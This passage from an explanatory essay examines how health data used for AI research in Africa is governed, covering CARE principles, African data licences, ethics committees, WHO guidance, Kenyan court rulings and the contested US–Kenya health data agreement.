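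The CARE principles apply a similar idea to data. An international network of Indigenous scholars developed them after a workshop in Botswana in 2018, as part of a movement for data sovereignty, the claim of a people or state to decide how others collect, store and use data about it. There are four principles:

1. Collective benefit: Indigenous peoples as a group gain from the use of their data.
2. Authority to control: they decide who may use the data and how.
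3. Responsibility: people who work with the data answer for how they use it.
4. Ethics: Indigenous peoples' rights and well-being come first at every stage, from collection to reuse.

CARE is binding only when an archive, funder or ethics committee adopts it. It also fits some African communities better than others. The San have a council that can give or refuse consent, but the patients of a Nairobi clinic have no such body. Many African governments say that all their citizens are indigenous, which would make the state the natural holder of CARE's "authority to control".

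A data licence has more legal force, because users must accept its terms to have any right to the data. Researchers at the University of Pretoria and at Strathmore University in Nairobi developed the Nwulite Obodo Open Data Licence. Users in Africa and other developing countries get easier terms, while users from richer countries are expected to share benefits with the community that supplied the data. Lelapa AI, a South African company, and its partners wrote the Esethu licence for a collection of isiXhosa speech. The licence is meant to use income from commercial users to fund the creation of more African-language data.

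Someone who breaks a licence can lose the right to use the data, and the owner can sue. But a small language project may not be able to afford a lawsuit in California, or even prove that a company trained a model on its recordings. The licences seem to have been used more for language data than for medical records. A hospital that adopted one would still need patients' consent or another legal basis, because a licence can't grant rights the hospital doesn't have.

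### What ethics committees can require

An ethics committee can stop a foreign research team that would ignore a village council, because most countries require a committee's approval for medical research on people, and journals and funders usually ask for proof of it. A committee could therefore make a local code binding in practice by refusing to approve any study that breaks it.

In November 2022, the Global Forum on Bioethics in Research brought 87 participants from 31 countries to Cape Town to discuss AI in global health research. Its report covers four problems: whether AI is appropriate for a task, whether a system made in one place will work in another, who answers for its decisions, and whether individual consent is enough. The report makes eight recommendations to the people who govern research, including assessing an AI system's impact, giving weight to the environment, and forming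 fair partnerships. The Forum can't enforce these recommendations, but an ethics committee could, for example by refusing to review proposals that lack an impact assessment.

The WHO's *Artificial intelligence-related health research* (2026) addresses the more basic problem that ethics committees never see much of the research. Many countries exempt studies that reuse existing data if the data are anonymous. According to the report, India requires ethics review for research that reuses medical records, while American rules exclude studies of records without identifying details. A team training a model on the same existing X-rays could therefore need approval in one country and not in the other.

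The exemption depends on anonymous data staying anonymous. In New Zealand, a researcher with ethics approval removed the identifying details from a set of chest X-rays and shared them with researchers worldwide. A later project showed that individual X-rays could be linked, so anyone with a named X-ray of a patient could find that patient in the set. The hosting platforms were then asked to take the images down, but this wouldn't have erased copies that researchers had already downloaded. TB screening programmes produce large numbers of chest X-rays.

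When researchers want to reuse identifiable records without asking patients again, the WHO points to three existing conditions for a waiver of consent. The study must be impractical without the waiver, it must have important social value, and it must pose no more than minimal risk to the participants or their group. The WHO also suggests that committees, or whoever else oversees the research, should:

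1. Check how the data were first collected, and whether people knew about it.
2. Make researchers who combine datasets explain what they gain by it and record the risk that someone could identify patients.
3. Where there is such a risk, have researchers seek consent for new data, or contact the people in old data so that they can opt out.

If researchers can't reach the people in old records and the risk is clear, the WHO says they shouldn't use the data. A committee that applied this rule firmly could stop some useful studies, though it would also give researchers a strong reason to reduce the risk first.

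The third waiver condition matters for communities because a study can harm a group without identifying anyone in it. If a model trained on anonymous records showed that HIV was especially common among fishermen on one lake, lenders or employers could turn away any fisherman from that lake, infected or not. The WHO wants researchers to avoid stigma both in how they carry out such studies and in how they report the results. It also wants researchers from rich countries to give local people a substantial role in designing the research.

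But involving people is weaker than needing their permission. The WHO goes further for private online groups. It thinks they should be able to refuse any research use of their data, and that individual members should be able to opt out even if the group accepts. Odero and colleagues want something very similar for African communities. It's odd that a private Facebook group for people with HIV should have a clearer right to refuse than a village whose clinic records contain the same information.

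Ethics committees have other limits. They usually review a study before it starts and may have no contact with it afterwards, although an AI tool can go from research to product in as little as 12 months. Companies may not submit their research for review. The WHO cites a collaboration in which Britain's National Health Service gave the AI company DeepMind identifiable patient records without explicit consent or a committee's approval. If a ministry buys a finished chatbot, the purchase may not count as research, in which case no ethics committee will review the chatbot.

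The WHO therefore wants other gatekeepers to help. A data access committee, which decides who may use a dataset, can review studies that ethics committees don't see, though it may miss harm to groups. Funders can write ethical requirements into their grant agreements. This could be the quickest way to get large companies and universities to follow a local standard, since a team that ignored it would risk losing its funding. The European Commission already expects the projects it funds to follow the TRUST code for research in poorer countries. The Gates Foundation could similarly require every clinic chatbot it funds to meet standards set by the patients who will use it.

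The WHO calls its suggestions a starting point, and they are not binding. Their effect will depend on whether national authorities write them into the rules committees must follow and whether committees get enough staff to apply them.

### Regional plans and national law

African governments have written a lot about AI and data, but few of the documents give a patient anything to enforce.

| Instrument | Who writes it | Whom it binds | What happens on breach | Use so far |
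|---|---|---|---|---|
| African Union AI strategy (2024) | The African Union, with African experts | No one | Nothing | Guides governments' own plans |
| African Union convention on cybersecurity and personal data (2014) | African Union states | States that ratify it | Penalties depend on each state's own law | In force since 2023, after 15 ratifications |
| Africa CDC health data governance framework | The African Union's public health agency | No one, unless states put it into law | Nothing by itself | Unclear whether governments have adopted it |
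| National AI strategies, such as Kenya's for 2025–2030 | Ministries | Officials, at most | Political criticism | Guide spending and new laws |
| Kenya's Data Protection Act (2019) | Parliament | Organisations that handle personal data, including clinics | Orders, fines and compensation | Complaints and court cases |

A government can endorse the African Union's strategy and then do nothing, as it can with the WHO's 2021 principles. Both can still matter indirectly, because officials often copy such texts when they draft laws. A continental framework on health data could also give small countries a common position in negotiations with a large company or a foreign government.

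National law has more immediate effects, as several recent Kenyan cases show, because a court order is harder for a company to ignore than a strategy. Gitonga reports in *Court blocks Rology operations over health data compliance failures* that a court ordered the government and health regulators to halt the activities of Rology, a firm that reads medical scans remotely, over failures to comply with health data rules.

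Individual patients may find the law less useful. Kenya's data regulator awarded 1.25 million shillings in a complaint about cameras at a clinic called Nutrihealth. In November 2026, the High Court set the award aside because the clinic hadn't had a proper hearing (Rijo, 2026, *Kenyan clinic Nutrihealth wins rehearing of KSh 1.25m CCTV privacy award*). The regulator's order about the cameras still stands, and the regulator will rehear the complaint in January 2027. But the judge said the Act gives the regulator no express power to decide damages. If other judges agree, patients may have to seek compensation in court, which few can afford.

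Kenya's constitution also requires public participation, and courts enforce this. A surgeon, Benjamin Gikenyi, challenged a 2% fee the government had introduced under its digital health regulations. In November 2026, the High Court ruled the fee unconstitutional because the government hadn't consulted the public adequately, according to allAfrica's *High Court Declares 2pc Hims Fee Deducted From Sha Unconstitutional* (2026). The judge gave the government 120 days to fix the problem. The government may well hold some meetings and bring back the same fee, since it has to consult the public but doesn't have to follow the public's views. Even so, a Kenyan who wants a say over a health AI system can invoke a legal right that an Australian or British juror may not have.

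### The US–Kenya health agreement

The most important test so far concerns foreign aid. After the United States closed its aid agency, USAID, in 2025, it began negotiating health agreements directly with governments. Kenya signed first, on 4 December 2025. The United States promised $1.6 billion over five years, and Kenya promised to spend an additional $850 million on health, so some reports put the total at $2.5 billion.

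A separate data-sharing agreement covers information from Kenya's national digital health systems. Maleche, Sekalala and Wafula (2025) describe its main terms in *Health Data Protection and Governance under the Kenya–US Health Agreement*. Kenya provides aggregated data, such as the number of patients on HIV treatment, and withholds data on individuals "to the maximum extent practical". The United States may use the data only for the purposes in the agreement and must take reasonable steps to keep it confidential. Kenya keeps sole ownership of the data, and Kenyan law prevails in a disagreement.

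As written, these terms protect patients fairly well. Maleche and colleagues doubt that Kenya can enforce them, because the country has no clear way to check what the United States does with the data, to make it delete any, or to stop it from merging Kenyan data into other datasets. They call this "data ownership without control". The permitted purposes, which include surveillance and analytics, are also so broad that a breach would be hard to prove.

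Aggregated data can also reveal information about individuals. If a village clinic reports one new HIV case in June among girls aged 15 to 19, and only one girl of that age came for a test, people who saw her there can work out her result. Statisticians usually hide very small numbers to prevent this. The exception for what is "practical" is more worrying, because it could allow named records in an emergency, when patients are least able to object.

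Enforcement also favors the United States. Human Rights Watch (2026) compared the agreements that the United States made with seven African countries and found that all of them allow direct US audits of health facilities. In six of the countries, including Kenya, the audits can cover up to 5% of facilities, and a country that refuses access could lose its aid. American officials can also ask for data to check that no US money pays for abortions. The United States can cut off money for HIV medicines if Kenya breaks its promises, but Kenya can do little about an American breach except complain or stop sending data, and it could lose the aid if it stops.

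Human Rights Watch adds that Kenya's agreement requires compliance with Kenyan law and consent from the data commissioner only for audit data. Maleche and colleagues found that the data-sharing agreement contains a broader promise to follow Kenyan law. The findings probably differ because they concern different documents. But a patient shouldn't need to compare two international agreements to learn whether her country's privacy law applies.

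Kenya's health data agreement with the US was still unpublished when the argument over it began. JURIST's *Kenya’s Health Data Deal With the US* (2026) notes that officials, including President William Ruto, were already promising that the data would not identify anyone. The Consumers Federation of Kenya and Senator Okiya Omtatah went to court separately.

The consumer group won the first order in December 2025, when a High Court judge suspended the agreement "insofar as it provides for or facilitates" the sharing of medical and other sensitive health data (The Standard, 2025). On 19 December, another judge suspended the whole agreement in Omtatah's case, *Okoiti v Prime Cabinet Secretary And Cabinet For Foreign and Diaspora Affairs* (High Court of Kenya, 2025). Omtatah argued that the agreement was in substance a treaty, so it needed public participation and Parliament's approval, and that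 it threatened patients' privacy. The government replied that it was a non-binding framework and that he had sued too early, since nobody had implemented it yet. The judge found only that Omtatah had an arguable case and didn't decide whether the agreement was lawful.

The doctors' union and HIV groups, some of the people closest to HIV care, asked the High Court to lift the suspension, the Kenyan newspaper Nation reported. The court let them join the case but refused their request because the government had already begun an appeal. The consumer group later tried to withdraw its petition, but a judge refused, saying courts must keep control of cases brought in the public interest, according to allAfrica's *Court Blocks Cofek Bid to Withdraw US-Kenya Health Data Case*.

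On 12 May 2026, the Court of Appeal lifted the suspension without yet giving its reasons, and the two governments launched the programme in June, as Africanews' *Despite outrage, Kenya and U.S. launch $1.6 billion health programme* (2026) reported. The court gave its reasons in October, as described in allAfrica's *Court of Appeal Clears Kenya-U.S. Health Deal for Implementation Pending Appeal* (2026). The government had said that blocking the agreement threatened programmes serving about 1.4 million Kenyans. The judges agreed that some patients could die if treatment for HIV, TB or malaria stopped, and that death is irreversible. They let the programme continue until the appeal is decided and left the constitutional questions open.

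Those questions were still open in late November 2026, when US envoy Carla Benini said the patient data were anonymised, according to The Rio Times' *US Envoy Defends Kenya Health Data Deal* (2026). A Kenyan court could still find the agreement unconstitutional.

The Court of Appeal was probably right to put treatment first, because Kenya is supposed to share mostly aggregated data. But its argument about irreversible harm also applies to privacy. If Kenya shares data for two years and then loses the case, its courts cannot undo the disclosure. The judges could perhaps have allowed the funding and medicines to continue while keeping the first, narrower order against data sharing. But the United States might then have withheld the money, and patients would have borne that risk.

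The case also suggests that a government can sometimes get better terms by bargaining. In its template agreement, the United States asked for 25 years of sharing specimens and data on new outbreaks, but Kenya limited this access, according to Devex. Human Rights Watch reports that Rwanda, Ethiopia, Uganda, Nigeria and Mozambique accepted specimen sharing as a condition of aid. By 1 July 2026, 34 countries had signed health agreements with the United States, 25 of them in Africa, according to the Center for Policy Impact's *Extractive Bilateralism*. Each negotiated separately with a much richer government, which is a good argument for a common African position, and a continental framework could provide one.

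### Whose sovereignty?

Omtatah and the Kenyan government both want to protect Kenyans' health data, but they disagree about who owns it. Kenya's Digital Health Act calls health data a strategic national asset. Omtatah says it belongs "to each individual", as quoted in Kenyans.co.ke's *Omtatah Breaks Silence After Court Ruled on His Petition* (2025). The San and the supporters of CARE would add a third owner, the community. A patient's refusal to share her records would stand on Omtatah's view, but the state or the community could override it on the others.

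Critics of data sovereignty worry that it strengthens the patient's own government, which is the one most dangerous to the patient. Maleche and colleagues cite reports that several governments, including Kenya's, used COVID-19 data to analyse people's private communications in the name of contact tracing. Uganda punishes same-sex conduct with life imprisonment, and Nigerian federal law punishes it with up to 14 years in prison. Uganda's agreement with the United States has some of the better privacy terms, because it requires compliance with Uganda's own data law. But a gay man with HIV in Kampala may fear the Ugandan police far more than an American official, and Ugandan ownership of his records does not reduce that fear.

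Community organisations used to give many gay and transgender patients care they could trust. Human Rights Watch says the new agreements send aid only to governments and were negotiated without civil society groups. Advocates in Kenya and Uganda fear that these patients will have to use public clinics, where staff might mistreat them or report them to the police. More national control could therefore leave them with less control over their own care.

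The objection is a strong argument against making state ownership the goal, but it doesn't show that communities could do without the state. The San could not have stopped the United States from negotiating with Kenya. Only governments can pass a privacy law or refuse a treaty, and only courts can suspend one. The Kenyan state also restrained itself to some extent, since its judges suspended the agreement for five months and its data commissioner has some say over audits.

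Communities can also be divided. The HIV groups that wanted the funding to go ahead had as good a claim to speak for patients as the campaigners who wanted the data protected. Maleche and Wafula, who work for a Kenyan legal network on HIV, are among the critics of the data terms, so even organisations that defend people with HIV worried about different risks. Nobody seems to have asked a representative group of patients which risk they would rather take, although a citizens' jury could have considered the question while the courts dealt with procedure.

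The most useful safeguards would bind the patient's own government as well as foreign ones. Maleche and colleagues recommend explicit barriers to keep health data from law enforcement, immigration control and employers. They also want independent audits that involve marginalised communities, public reports on how shared data are used, and more resources for the data commissioner. Audits would be more effective if patients' representatives could choose what to inspect and publish what they found, and more effective still if a council could suspend data sharing until the problem was fixed.

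Clinics can also protect patients by recording less, since the police can't take a list of gay patients that was never made. But a programme that doesn't know which patients are gay can't tell whether its HIV tests are reaching gay men, and nobody can check how well a model trained on its records serves them. A community organisation that patients trust could keep those details and give the ministry only totals, with the small numbers hidden. This would need a law that stops the police from taking the organisation's files, and a government that imprisons gay men is unlikely to pass one.
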